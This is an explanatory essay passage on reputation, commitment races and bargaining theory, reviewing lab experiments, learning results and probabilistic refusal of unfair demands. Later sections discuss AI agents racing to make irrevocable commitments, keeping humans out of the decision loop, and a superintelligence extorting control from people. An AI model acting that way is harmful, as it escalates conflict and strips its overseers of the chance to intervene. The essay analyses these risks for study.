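| Chance that resolve stays the same (p) | Offer needed for an irresolute defender to reveal itself | Value of a reputation to a resolute defender |
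|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22 | 8 |
| 80% | 26 | 4 |
| 100% | 30 | 0 |

When p is 60%, an irresolute defender accepts 22 and a resolute one refuses, so the challenger learns which type it faces. When p is 100%, the challenger would have to offer 30, which a resolute defender would also accept, so the challenger would learn nothing from acceptance. The last column shows why a resolute defender wants a reputation when resolve can change. The reputation benefits the defender only if its resolve later falls, because it can then rely on its reputation instead of its willingness to fight.

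This helps to explain why studies find stronger effects when disputes involve the same region or the same adversary, where resolve probably lasts longer. Sartori also applies her point about larger future disputes to the Korean War. If American leaders expected much more important crises in Europe, she argues, fighting in Korea was unlikely to earn them a reputation for resolve.

Press's negative findings on the 1930s do not fit the theory neatly. As Sartori acknowledges, they come from repeated crises with the same adversary, where reputations should have been relatively likely to form. One could reply that these disputes were too similar, or that the military balance was changing too quickly. But without a separate measure of how long resolve lasts, almost any finding could be made to fit the theory after the fact.

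### Building a reputation for toughness in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can remove some of this uncertainty, because the researchers know which players are strong. In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had each defender face either four or eight potential challengers in turn. One third of defenders were committed, meaning they earned more by fighting a challenger than by giving way. The rest were uncommitted and had a reason to bluff. Challengers knew these proportions but not which kind of defender they faced, and they could see how the defender had responded to earlier challenges.

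An uncommitted defender earned 300 points if nobody challenged it, 160 if it gave way and 70 if it fought. Fighting therefore earned it 90 points less than giving way, while deterring a later challenger earned it 140 more. A defender gained overall from fighting the first challenger if this deterred at least one of the others. In the standard model, every uncommitted defender who faces eight challengers would fight any of the first three, and those three don't challenge because they foresee this.

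The players, from Princeton University's subject pool, behaved quite differently. Most first challengers went ahead, including more than 80% of those in the four-challenger game, where the model predicted about 36%. Most uncommitted defenders gave way to them. The defenders facing eight challengers had more to gain from a reputation than those facing four, but they fought the first challenger less often, by about 24 percentage points. Nearly half of the players in the defender's role never tried to build a reputation. Some said afterwards that they had just chosen the option worth 160 points every time.

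Fighting early paid off, because defenders who fought the first challenger earned less in that encounter but more in the later ones. Challengers were significantly more likely to challenge a defender who had previously backed down. In separate sessions where each defender met only one challenger, uncommitted defenders fought 8% of the time, so most of the fighting in the longer games was probably meant to build a reputation rather than driven by a taste for conflict.

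The experiment partly supports the argument that weak parties copy strong ones until firmness stops being informative. In the model, every uncommitted defender fights the first challenger, so a defender who fights still has only a one-third chance of being committed. But even after four repetitions of the game, about half of the uncommitted defenders with eight challengers gave way to the first. If committed defenders always fought, a defender who had fought once was then about 50% likely to be committed, so fighting was stronger evidence of commitment than the model predicts.

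Later in each game, the uncommitted defenders made the opposite mistake. Those who had not yet backed down usually kept fighting until only one challenger remained, when they had little left to gain from a reputation. Some players said they did not want anyone to see them back down. A long record of firmness can therefore come from people who like to appear strong, as well as from people who would do well in a fight.

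Tingley and Walter take their results as evidence against Mercer and Press, since backing down left defenders worse off when others could see it and the game continued. This is convincing for games like theirs, where a defender's record ought to be a good guide. Each defender stayed committed or uncommitted for the whole sequence, the stakes were the same each time, and later challengers saw exactly what had happened. Defenders could not respond to success by demanding more, and challengers could not choose which defender to face. The experiment shows that people can use such a record, but it does not show that international crises provide one.

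The stakes were also small. Players earned between $18 and $30 for a little under an hour, and a player who misjudged an opponent lost a small part of that. Leaders have far more reason to think carefully and can consult advisers, so they may bluff more skilfully than students. If so, their records would be less informative than the players'. Tingley and Walter suspect that leaders nevertheless differ in ability and preferences much as the players did.

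### When the less determined drop out

Konrad and Morath (2019), in *Escalation in conflict games*, studied what people learn from a series of contests against changing opponents. Their 422 participants, mostly students in Munich, competed in pairs for a prize of 450 points. Each player chose how many points to invest and lost those points whether or not they won. Each stage had a one-third chance of settling the contest, and if it did, each player's chance of winning equalled their share of the total investment. A player who invested 60 against an opponent's 40 therefore had a 20% chance of winning at that stage (one third of 60%). If nobody won, everyone still in the game moved on to another opponent, for up to five stages. Participants played this game 15 times.

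Each stage offered the same prize at the same odds, so players who cared only about money and knew that everyone else did too should have invested the same amount in every stage. Konrad and Morath instead expected players to differ in how much they wanted to win. They classed players who had invested more than average in the first five games as strong, and the rest as weak.

In one version of the experiment, players could ask to leave after the first stage and collect 60 points. About half asked, and weak players were 15 to 24 percentage points more likely to ask than strong ones. After this opportunity to leave, average investment rose by 23%.

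An average can rise in this way even if nobody becomes more aggressive. Suppose half the players always invest 20 and the other half always invest 60, for an average of 40. If half of the low investors leave, the average rises to about 47. Konrad and Morath attribute the escalation to this kind of selection, though they also estimate that the weak players who stayed invested about 5 points more than before.

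This supports Fearon's argument that the parties still in a dispute are more determined than those who entered it. Anyone who judged the later opponents by the average first-stage player would have underestimated them. The researchers had also seen how the players who left had behaved before leaving, whereas in real crises it is much harder to know how determined a country was if it dropped its claim early or never made one.

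When nobody could leave, investment rose only slightly, and the increase came from the weak players. They added about 1.5 points at each stage, or 6 points by the fifth, while strong players showed no clear change. A plausible explanation is that weak players discovered how many of the others were also weak, which made competing more worthwhile. Their earlier caution was then a poor guide to how hard they would fight later. Konrad and Morath do not rule out that people generally tend to invest more as a contest goes on.

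They also asked players to predict how much their opponents would invest. In early games, strong players predicted about 26 points more than weak players did, although both faced opponents from the same population. The gap narrowed as players gained experience but did not disappear. People seem to use themselves as a guide when they know little about an opponent, which is another reason they may misjudge its strength.

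Players whose first opponent invested more than they had predicted were more likely to ask to leave, even though they would face somebody else next. This was reasonable, because the computer matched players within small groups, typically of eight, so one aggressive opponent was some evidence about the rest. But the prize was worth only €9, and players were paid for just three of the 15 games. It is uncertain whether a government would abandon a claim as readily after one unexpectedly hard contest with a different rival.

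## Whether AI agents can foresee each other's commitments

Governments and players in laboratory experiments mostly have to guess what an opponent will do from what it has done before. AI agents may have better evidence, because they might also read each other's programs, and two agents built the same way may reason alike, so each could use its own reasoning to predict the other's. If each could predict the other's demand, they could avoid making incompatible demands. For example, an agent that knows its rival will insist on 0.7 of the pie can settle for 0.3.

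### Learning from behaviour

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives the best-known result in favour of learning. In its model, the same players play a game infinitely many times. Each starts with a belief about the others' strategies, where a strategy is a full plan of what to do after every possible history of play. Each player updates this belief by Bayes's rule and always chooses the best reply to its current belief. If the initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, the players will predict each other accurately in the long run, and their play will come close to a Nash equilibrium.

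The condition on initial beliefs, which game theorists call a "grain of truth", matters most. Each player must give some probability, however small, to the strategy its opponent is actually using. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that its rival tosses a fair coin each round to choose between demanding 0.4 and demanding 0.6, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the rival always demands 0.6. If the rival does always demand 0.6, the agent will be 91% sure of this after ten rounds. But if the rival alternates between the two demands, the agent will soon be certain that it is watching coin tosses. It will never learn the pattern, because it gave alternation no probability at the start.

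The condition can hold even if the players don't start in equilibrium. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, retell Kalai and Lehrer's example of two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then to defect for good. Whatever odds a player gives to the possible rounds, its own best plan has the same form, such as cooperating until just before the other is likely to defect. Each player's actual plan is therefore one the other considered possible.

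Even when the condition holds, the theorem is of limited help in a commitment race. A Nash equilibrium may give one party nearly everything, so each party still has a reason to influence which equilibrium they learn. They also learn by playing, and the early rounds may include the collisions they want to avoid. If they can bind themselves permanently, they may have only one round in which to learn.

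### When the best reply is one the other ruled out

No belief lets an agent learn every strategy, so keeping an open mind does not guarantee that it meets the condition. For any forecasting rule, there is a strategy that always plays left when the rule assigns left a chance of 50% or less, and always plays right otherwise. Against that strategy, the forecast chance of left is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in every round.

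An agent therefore has to limit the strategies it considers possible, but even reasonable limits can exclude the strategy the other agent will play. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that in many repeated games, players with suitably diverse beliefs will each choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played.

Matching pennies gives a simple example. Two players each turn a penny to heads or tails. One wins if the pennies match, and the other wins if they differ. Each player believes that the other chooses by tossing a biased coin every round, and considers every possible bias. As the game goes on, each estimates the other's supposed bias more precisely. But a player does best to choose heads or tails rather than toss a coin, unless the two are equally good replies. Neither player tosses a coin, so both are wrong about what the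 other is doing.

Nachbar (1996), in a working paper of the same title, explains why this is hard to avoid. In matching pennies, any plan that doesn't randomise has a counter-plan that beats it in every round. A player who thinks its own plan is best must therefore be confident that its opponent will not use the counter-plan. But the counter-plan is hardly more complicated than the plan, since a few extra lines of code are enough to translate one player's choices into the other's replies. A player with no bias towards particular outcomes should have considered it. Similarly, an agent that considers only opponents whose strategies stay below some level of complexity will need a strategy above that level to make the best use of its forecasts.

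The result holds however patient the players are in matching pennies and in Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. If the players are impatient enough, it also holds in any game, such as Chicken, where no action is always at least as good as the alternatives. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2005) generalizes the argument. Nachbar claims only that caution and good reasoning cannot guarantee that learning succeeds, not that learning must fail or is even likely to.

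Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that the requirement is too strict. He calls Nachbar's counter-plan an "evil twin". A player gains by following it in matching pennies, but in many coordination games they would hurt themselves as well as the other player, so a rational opponent would not keep following it. Players only need to be able to learn the play that results when both choose well, and Norman shows that this is possible in many coordination games. Once two players have settled into a routine, each does the same thing every round. A player who expects the other to act like a biased coin can learn this, because a coin that always lands heads also does the same thing every round.

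Chicken is more like these games than like matching pennies, since two drivers who keep crashing both have a reason to change. Norman's argument therefore weakens the case that bargainers cannot learn to predict each other. It does not show how often they will crash before they learn, or which one will swerve.

### Rational players who never learn

Foster and Young (2001) give a stronger negative result in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. In their version of matching pennies, neither player knows how much the other values the prizes. B buys A an ice cream cone if both pennies show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. A buys B a Coke if A shows heads and B shows tails, and a bag of chips in the opposite case.

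If B has been alternating and seems due to play tails, A predicts tails and plays tails to match. But if B is also good at predicting, B foresees this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both players can be right only if at least one of them randomises.

A rational player randomises only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. If B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127, B will randomise only if its tastes for cones, chips, cokes and shakes balance exactly at that probability. B could have reached only finitely many predictions after ten rounds, but its tastes could take any value in a continuous range, so the chance of an exact balance is zero. In every round, at least one player must therefore be predicting badly.

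This simple argument applies to players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young prove a version for players who plan ahead and use any learning rule based on observed actions. Their result covers two-player games close to pure conflict, in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near an equilibrium.

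Both sides in bargaining want to avoid a collision, so it is not close to pure conflict. Foster and Young extend their result to all finite games, but only by adding random errors to the payoffs. These errors can be large enough to turn any game into one like matching pennies, so we learn little from the extension about parties who know they are bargaining. The argument also assumes that players never accept an action even slightly worse than the best one. Players who were content with nearly the best action could randomise more easily.

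Foster and Young add that an outside observer may see regularities that do not help the players. A variation on Chicken shows how this could happen in bargaining. With the payoffs used earlier, a driver does best to go straight if the other is less than 10% likely to do so. Two drivers estimate this chance from each other's past choices, starting from the same low guess. Both go straight and crash until their estimates rise above 10%, then both swerve until the estimates fall below 10% again. From then on they crash about once every ten rounds.

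Each driver goes straight 10% of the time, as in the equilibrium where both randomise. In that equilibrium, however, the drivers choose independently, so they crash in only about one round in a hundred. Each of these learners correctly estimates how often the other goes straight but still fails to predict the next crash.

Wyeth and colleagues show that the grain-of-truth problem has a general solution in theory. They build a class of strategies that includes every strategy a computer can carry out and the best replies to beliefs about that class. Their players can consult a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will probably do, even when that program consults the oracle too. A program might query the oracle about whether it is more likely to choose left, and then do the reverse. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, so the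 program chooses left half the time.

With these beliefs, players in a known game that repeats forever converge to approximate equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues also show that a computer can approximate the oracle ever more closely, though it cannot compute how close the approximation is. So it is logically possible for ideal reasoners to predict each other. But these players, too, have unlimited time to learn, which agents in a commitment race do not.

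### What an old record leaves open

AI agents might have long records of dealing with each other. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* considers whether Alice could use such a record to predict Bob's next commitment. It is unclear how she should extrapolate from it. Bob's past decisions depended on his beliefs at the time about how others reason, and he has since updated those beliefs, partly by trying to predict others. The earlier encounters may also have had much lower stakes, or have taken place where laws and institutions restrained both sides.

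This can matter a lot in the simple model of the race, where a party gains by committing if it thinks its rival is less likely to commit than the equilibrium chance. With a demand of 0.8 and a loss of 0.5 from conflict, that chance is 30%. Suppose Bob used to think that 50% of his rivals would commit, so he waited in all of his last 100 encounters. Laplace's rule gives a 99% chance that he will wait again. But if he has since learned that only 20% of rivals commit, he will commit this time.

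Changes in the stakes can have the same effect. Suppose Bob thinks 40% of rivals commit. If conflict would only lose him the deal, he will commit as long as he thinks fewer than 60% of rivals do, so he commits. If conflict would also do him harm equal to the value of the whole pie, that threshold falls to 20%, so he waits. His record in small disputes would then make him look more aggressive than he will be in a large one.

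Alice could correct for this if she knew how Bob's beliefs and stakes had changed. But some of the beliefs that matter are about Alice, including what Bob expects her to infer from his record. DiGiovanni concludes that evidence and reasonable starting assumptions allow many different predictions. He also questions whether results like Kalai and Lehrer's apply to this problem, because a party may prefer not to learn about its rival before committing.

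### Reading the other's program

If Alice and Bob each bargain through a program, Alice's program can read Bob's instead of guessing from his record. One way to predict what Bob's program will do is to run it. But if Bob's program also runs Alice's, each simulation contains another, and neither program ever finishes.

In a prisoner's dilemma, programs can avoid this by comparing their text. Suppose each party gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other party gets 0. Each party hands its decision to a program that can read the other party's program. In the 1980s, the economist Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both parties submit this program, they both get 3. A party that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

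This is a conditional commitment, since what the program does depends on what the other party has committed to. It lets even purely self-interested parties cooperate in a single encounter, because each program responds to the other.

A program that cooperates only when its opponent's text matches its own is fragile, because one extra blank line makes it defect against an otherwise identical program. More robust programs look for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. Others cooperate outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulate the opponent and copy its choice. If that probability is 5%, a chain of such simulations ends after about 20 steps on average.

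In the prisoner's dilemma, both parties can agree to aim for mutual cooperation, but in bargaining they disagree about which outcome to aim for. Clifton notes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that conditional commitments combined with a shared source of randomness can make any efficient outcome an equilibrium, as long as each party gets more than it could guarantee itself. A program that insists on at least 70% of the pie can be part of an equilibrium, and so can one that insists on at least half. Alice and Bob can therefore choose incompatible programs.

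### Why Bob may choose without looking

In DiGiovanni's example, Alice and Bob can both make fully credible conditional commitments, and neither has relevant private information. He asks why they might still make incompatible demands.

Bob could try to avoid a clash by reading Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own. But if her program can detect whether he has read it, she has an incentive to make it demand more when he has. If Bob reads her program, he probably plans to adapt his demand to hers, so he is more likely to give way.

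Suppose Alice's program takes 0.8 of the pie if Bob looks at it before choosing, leaving him 0.2. If he instead chooses blindly and demands half, he thinks there is a 70% chance that her program will accept. Otherwise they fight, and he loses c. Choosing blindly therefore gives him an average of 0.35 − 0.3c, which is more than 0.2 whenever c is less than half the pie. If c is larger, or if he dislikes risk, he would rather look and take the 0.2.

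Alice may be able to do the same without a special clause. DiGiovanni points out that she could watch the server and, once Bob has looked, lock in a program that always makes high demands.

Her plan is also a gamble, because a Bob who looks might hold out for half anyway. If the alternative is an even split and conflict leaves her with nothing, demanding 0.8 is better for her only if more than 62.5% of those who look give way. If conflict also causes her a loss equal to half the pie, the threshold rises to 77%. A Bob who cares only about consequences will give way once he sees that her commitment is irrevocable. She has more to fear from a Bob whose policy is to refuse unfair demands, even when refusing leaves him worse off.

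Bob would do better if he could look secretly. But if Alice knew that secret looking was possible, she might suspect everyone of it and demand more from them all. Bob would then want to prove that he had not looked, which may be difficult when software is so easy to copy. Like Schelling's bargainer who cannot receive messages, Bob gains from his ignorance only if Alice knows about it.

Instead of looking, Bob could choose a program that starts with a high demand, say 0.6, and lowers it to 0.4 if the two programs' demands clash. If Alice's program can recognise this fallback, it can demand 0.6 and still reach a deal, even if she would have demanded only half from an inflexible Bob. Flexibility protects Bob from conflict but gives Alice a reason to demand more. If he is willing to risk conflict, he may choose a program with no fallback.

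Alice faces the same choice. If both decide not to look or yield, they are back to making demands without seeing each other's, even though they could read each other's code. DiGiovanni claims that this can happen but rejects the idea that it is inevitable. Some fallback rules, including those that bring about safe Pareto improvements, may also avoid rewarding a higher demand.

The argument also shows why it can be misleading to think of Bob as trying to "move first", which taken literally might mean ignoring everything about Alice. He has a reason to avoid a piece of information only if he expects to do worse by responding to it. He may expect this from news of a high demand, but not from news that she has offered to limit the damage if their demands clash.

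### Reasoning alike

Two agents might coordinate without records or inspection if they make decisions in the same way. If Alice and Bob are exact copies in identical situations, they will make the same choice. Alice can reason that if she commits to demanding 0.8 of the pie, Bob will too and they will fight, but if she waits, they will split it equally. To reason this way, she needs a decision theory that lets her treat her choice as evidence about Bob's, or as settling it, even though she cannot influence him.

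Even a moderate chance that the agents are alike can prevent a collision. In the earlier model of the race, with a demand of 0.8 and a loss of 0.5 from conflict, suppose Alice thinks there is a probability r that Bob will do whatever she does, and that otherwise he will wait. If she commits, she averages 0.8(1 − r) − 0.5r, and if she waits, she gets 0.5 either way. Waiting is therefore better if r exceeds 0.3/1.3, or about 23%.

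However, sharing a decision theory is not enough to make agents alike in this sense. DiGiovanni distinguishes an agent's decision theory from its whole decision procedure, the process that leads from its evidence to its choice of program. Two agents with the same theory might model the bargaining problem differently, notice different evidence about their rivals, or take different shortcuts when an exact calculation is too hard. One might then put the chance that its rival will commit at 20% and the other at 40%, so they would act differently in the version of the race with a 30% threshold.

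Agents that use the same procedure can still make incompatible demands if their positions differ. If the two farmers dividing 120 hectares both followed the rule "insist on whichever respectable standard of fairness gives me more," they would reason in the same way but demand 80 and 60 hectares. They need a procedure that picks the same division whichever farmer uses it.

It is also unclear why agents would converge on one procedure. The best way to bargain depends on whom an agent meets, unlike many technical problems, where a method either works or does not and capable agents may all find the best one. An agent may learn to be demanding if its rivals mostly gave in, or cautious if they were mostly stubborn, and in either case it may be right about the rivals it met.

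DiGiovanni thinks a more realistic picture is several clusters of rational agents, where only agents in the same cluster can predict each other accurately from similarity alone. If there were four equally large clusters and Alice could not tell which one Bob belonged to, the chance that they were alike would be 25%, and by the calculation above she should wait. With five clusters the chance would be 20%, and she should commit. Inspection could help by revealing which cluster a rival belongs to, but it would also give Alice the kind of information that Bob may want her to use against him, or that she may prefer not to have.

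Updatelessness does not solve the problem either. An updateless agent can ask which policy a wiser version of itself would have chosen before learning about the rival. This may save it from a foolish commitment, such as one made before it had thought of another standard of fairness. But if both agents ignore what they know about each other's demands, each is again choosing without seeing the other's choice. Each will make a high demand if it started out thinking the other would probably yield, and nothing guarantees that these starting beliefs agree.

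### Credibility, speed and delegation

AI could make commitments more credible, because a program can follow complicated conditions exactly and a rival may be able to check what it will do. An AI system could also keep promises that people cannot, such as a promise to erase from its memory information that another party showed it in confidence.

The same ability can make threats more effective. Ransomware works better if victims believe that paying will get their data back, so a criminal who can prove it will can extort more. A state that could attach complex conditions to an automated weapon might use it to extract concessions that no human commander could credibly demand.

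Delegation can make a commitment credible because nobody can then stop it from being carried out. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to ensure nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were incapacitated. A party that wants to convince its rival has an incentive to keep people out of the decision to act, but those people might notice that two commitments clash or that a warning is false.

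Keeping a person involved does not always help. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both crew members. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

AI agents may also act too fast for anyone to step in. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes as automated traders reacted to events and to each other. Later studies found that high-frequency trading contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The traders were competing over prices rather than racing to make commitments, and a temporary halt gave people time to respond. Two agents that made irrevocable commitments at that speed could be locked into a conflict before their owners knew the agents were bargaining.

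Speed does not have to make matters worse, because fast agents could also exchange many proposals before a deadline that would leave human negotiators no time to talk. The danger comes when an agent can commit faster than it can learn what its rival will do, or when it prefers not to learn.

### Will capable agents see the danger and wait?

Conflict leaves all sides worse off than some bargain they could have struck. An optimist can argue that highly capable agents will understand this, see that racing to commit is dangerous, and wait before committing. Moderate demands are also safer than greedy ones, because a wider range of rivals will accept them. Human evolution may have favoured a preference for equal division for the same reason.

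Clifton adds that AGIs may be far better than humans at proving what they intend. An AGI could let rivals inspect copies of it until they understood its commitments. If full inspection would expose a weakness, the AGIs' copies could examine each other and report only what the parties needed for a bargain. Two AGIs could also build a successor together whose goal was to carry out their treaty.

These abilities address some major causes of war. Better disclosure could help when states fight because neither knows how strong the other is, and more credible commitments could help when they fight because neither trusts the other to keep a deal. But Clifton argues that agents could still make incompatible commitments even with perfect disclosure and credibility, because they may have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

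The optimistic argument is strongest in hindsight. Before the outcome is known, each agent may still expect to gain by risking a commitment. For example, Alice and Bob might each think there is a 20% chance that the other will commit. If the demand is 0.8 and the loss from conflict is 0.5, committing is worth 0.54 on average and waiting only 0.44. Both therefore commit and lose 0.5 each, and afterwards each wishes it had waited and accepted 0.2.

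Even capable agents that judge each other accurately can make incompatible commitments. In the symmetric equilibrium of that model, this sometimes happens because each agent knows how likely the other is to commit but not what it will do this time.

If Alice and Bob could each verify that the other had not yet committed, they might agree to wait. But Alice would have to check more than Bob's own program, since he might already have handed his commitment to another system. Proving that no commitment exists anywhere may be much harder than proving that a particular one does.

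Agents may also be able to fight before they are good at avoiding fights. Clifton describes an early period in which AI systems could start destructive conflicts but could not yet read each other's workings, redesign themselves or think far enough ahead about future disputes. Even an agent that knew how to become more transparent might put off doing so if the work was slow and rivals were gaining power in the meantime. Later agents might be so complex that working out how willing they are to fight would take too much computation for anyone else.

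Clifton warns that making commitments somewhat more credible could increase the total damage from conflict by encouraging agents to make more threats, even if perfect credibility and disclosure would remove some causes of war. An agent that excels at science or engineering might still handle commitments and threats badly, since those fields seldom involve an opponent that changes its behaviour in response to being understood.

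## Whether a fixed policy of refusing unfair demands ends the race

Racing to commit helps a bargainer only if a rival gives way. Kokotajlo's bullies commit early because they expect their rivals to accept whatever is left, so they would have no reason to hurry against a rival that responded differently. In reply to Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky proposed refusing an unfair demand some of the time, just often enough that the other side does not gain by making the demand, however early or firmly it committed.

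### Refusing just often enough

Suppose Yudkowsky and another party are dividing $10, and he thinks $5 each is fair. If the other party demands $6, he accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The other party then gets slightly less than $5 on average (just under $6 × 5/6), so it would have done better to ask for $5. Committing to the $6 demand earlier or more firmly doesn't help, because his chance of accepting depends only on the size of the demand.

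More generally, let d be the demand and f the share the refuser considers fair for the party making it. The refuser accepts any demand up to f, and accepts a larger one with probability just under f/d. The table shows the results when f is $5.

| Demand (d) | Chance of acceptance (f/d) | Average for the party making the demand | Average for the refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
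| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

These figures leave out the small margin that makes an unfair demand earn slightly less than a fair one. In the version in *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, the margin grows with the demand. If the refuser subtracts one percentage point from the chance of accepting a $6 demand and two from the chance of accepting a $7 demand, those demands earn $4.94 and $4.86 on average.

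The rule removes the profit from asking for too much but is not meant to hurt the other party, who may have made "an honest mistake," as Yudkowsky puts it in a passage quoted in *Probabilistic Negotiation*. Refusing every demand above $5 would also discourage greed, but the refuser would get nothing whenever the other party made such a mistake. A reader of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, an essay that applies the rule to threats in general, suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer. An even split would still be the proposer's best choice, but a $4 offer would be accepted only 40% of the time. Yudkowsky's rule is the most lenient one that works, since accepting with any probability above f/d would let the other party earn more than f on average by demanding d.

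Refusing still costs money once the other party has demanded $6. Accepting would bring $4 for certain, while the rule brings $3.33 on average. The refuser gives up an average of 67 cents to keep a policy that should stop most rivals from making such demands.

Whether the rule is worth following depends on how many rivals take it into account. Suppose a fraction q of them would demand $6 from a party that always accepts but only $5 from one that follows the rule, and the rest demand $6 from everybody. Always accepting yields $4. Following the rule yields an average of 5q + 3.33(1 − q) dollars, which is higher if q is above 40%. Refusing everything under $5 is better than always accepting only if q is above 80%. If the greedy demand is $9 instead of $6, following the rule is better than always accepting if q is above 10%.

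The rule requires fewer refusals when a clash is more destructive. In the version of Chicken used earlier, a driver gains 1 by going straight alone and loses 10 in a crash. Against a rival who has thrown away the steering wheel, a driver can swerve just under 91% of the time and still leave the rival worse off, on average, than if both had swerved. But this driver averages −1.82, compared with −1 from always swerving.

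### When the parties disagree about what is fair

Kokotajlo's two AGIs ended up in all-out war because they had different definitions of bullying. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the same disagreement would usually do much less damage. Suppose one party sincerely thinks it should get $6 of the $10, and the other thinks $5 each is fair. The first demands $6, and the second accepts five times out of six. On average the first gets $5 and the second about $3.33, so together they lose about $1.67 of the $10.

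The waste grows as the two sides disagree more about what is fair. When the first of the two farmers demands 80 of the 120 hectares and the second thinks 60 each is fair, the second accepts 75% of the time, so on average 30 hectares sit idle. If someone sincerely demanded $9 of the $10 from a person who thinks an equal split is fair, almost half the money would be wasted on average.

The average loss stays limited even if every refusal starts a fight. If a fight costs each party c dollars on top of the lost deal, the refuser can accept a $6 demand with probability (5 + c)/(6 + c) and still make it unprofitable. When c is $10, the parties fight one time in sixteen and lose a combined $1.88 on average. Their average combined loss stays below $2 however large c is, because the refuser needs to refuse less often as c grows. A low average is less reassuring if the parties meet only once and the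 fight is a war.

The calculation also requires the refuser to know how much the other party would gain from the demand and lose from a fight. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends never giving in to a threat when you know nothing about the other party's payoffs. Two strangers who both follow that advice could end up in a fight as bad as the one between Kokotajlo's AGIs.

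Parties that keep meeting could waste less by revising their ideas of fairness. One reader of the essay doubted that this was safe, since a party that revises its view after many refusals may be open to exploitation again. The reader added that if the parties never revise, disputes much more complicated than dividing $10 could be almost as wasteful as if neither ever gave in. The reply was that a party dealing with aliens probably should not revise its view, and certainly not towards an asymmetric split.

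### Ways around the rule

In the simplest case, the other party makes one demand and the refuser answers once. If the other party can try again after each refusal, and the refuser judges every demand separately, the other party can start at $9 and lower its demand by a dollar after each refusal, stopping at $5. It then gets $8.33 on average.

The refuser could vow to reject all later demands above $5. But the other party could still demand $9 first and settle for $5 if that failed, which would earn it $7.22 on average. A remedy suggested under the essay is to reject every opening demand, explain the rule, and apply it only to the other party's final position. However, people sometimes have good reasons to reopen talks. A seller may try another buyer, get a worse price than expected, and come back with a better offer. The refuser may not be able to tell whether this is a tactic.

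It can also be unclear whether there is anyone to deter. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill, because refusing to swerve does not deter boulders. A rival therefore has a reason to appear impossible to deter, or to act through something that is. Companies do something similar when they have customers negotiate with staff who have no authority to change the terms. The essay's defenders answer that an agent should refuse to swerve for any boulder that somebody created because they expected the agent to swerve. This works only if the agent can find out where the boulder came from.

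Not every unwelcome consequence is a threat. When borrowers stop paying, a bank repossesses their houses to get its money back, and it would do so even if the prospect of repossession never changed any borrower's behaviour. A borrower who refused to pay on principle would still lose the house.

### Would AI systems follow such a policy?

Kokotajlo largely agrees with Yudkowsky about sophisticated agents, and thinks that those worthy of being called rational will probably handle these situations gracefully. But his original argument was about consequentialists in his narrow sense, who would not follow the rule. Once such an agent faces a demand for $6, accepting $4 has better consequences than a gamble worth $3.33.

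He is not confident that the first AGIs will be more sophisticated than this. Experts asked to define rationality would probably describe an agent that makes the best reply to whatever its opponent does, and developers might build that in deliberately. A young system might also pick up the idea from its surroundings, as people do, or learn to act this way because doing so works well without an opponent and often with one. By the time such a system could redesign itself, it might already be thinking about commitment races and caught in one.

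On the other hand, Kokotajlo expects few agents to start out as pure consequentialists. Evolution and culture have given people defences against exploitation, and AGIs may acquire some too. The more rivals have such defences, the more likely a bully is to waste its resources on fights. He also suggests that an AGI could wait until it has found a good way to bargain before thinking about what hostile agents might commit to.

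Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, is less optimistic because humans often give in to threats, and AGIs that learn from humans or defer to them may do no better. Kokotajlo replies that human society mostly functions anyway. Many people would pay a ransom for a relative, but kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Dai thinks exploitation by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could be much worse. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and prevent rebellions, whereas a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI that serves it and hand over control.

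Dai also doubts that anyone has a solution, even in theory. Yudkowsky has described what he would do in one game, but Dai does not know how to extend that reasoning into a decision theory, even an informal one. Dai has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and says others got stuck at about the same point. He suggests there may be no better solution than for every agent to race as cleverly as it can, or to mix racing with cooperation.

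Yudkowsky accepted part of this criticism, agreeing that there is a basic structural problem he does not know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties that a solution should have. So the arithmetic shows that a good response exists in a simple game with known payoffs and an agreed idea of fairness, but nobody has derived that response from a general theory of rational choice.

### When the other side uses the same argument

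A fixed policy of refusing unfair demands works against rivals who adjust their demands to it. DiGiovanni objects that rivals may have the same reason not to adjust as the refuser has. A rival could reason that compromising will lose it bargaining power, and so bind itself never to accept a merely fair share. It may keep making its demand even against parties that refuse, because it judged beforehand that the policy would benefit it on average.

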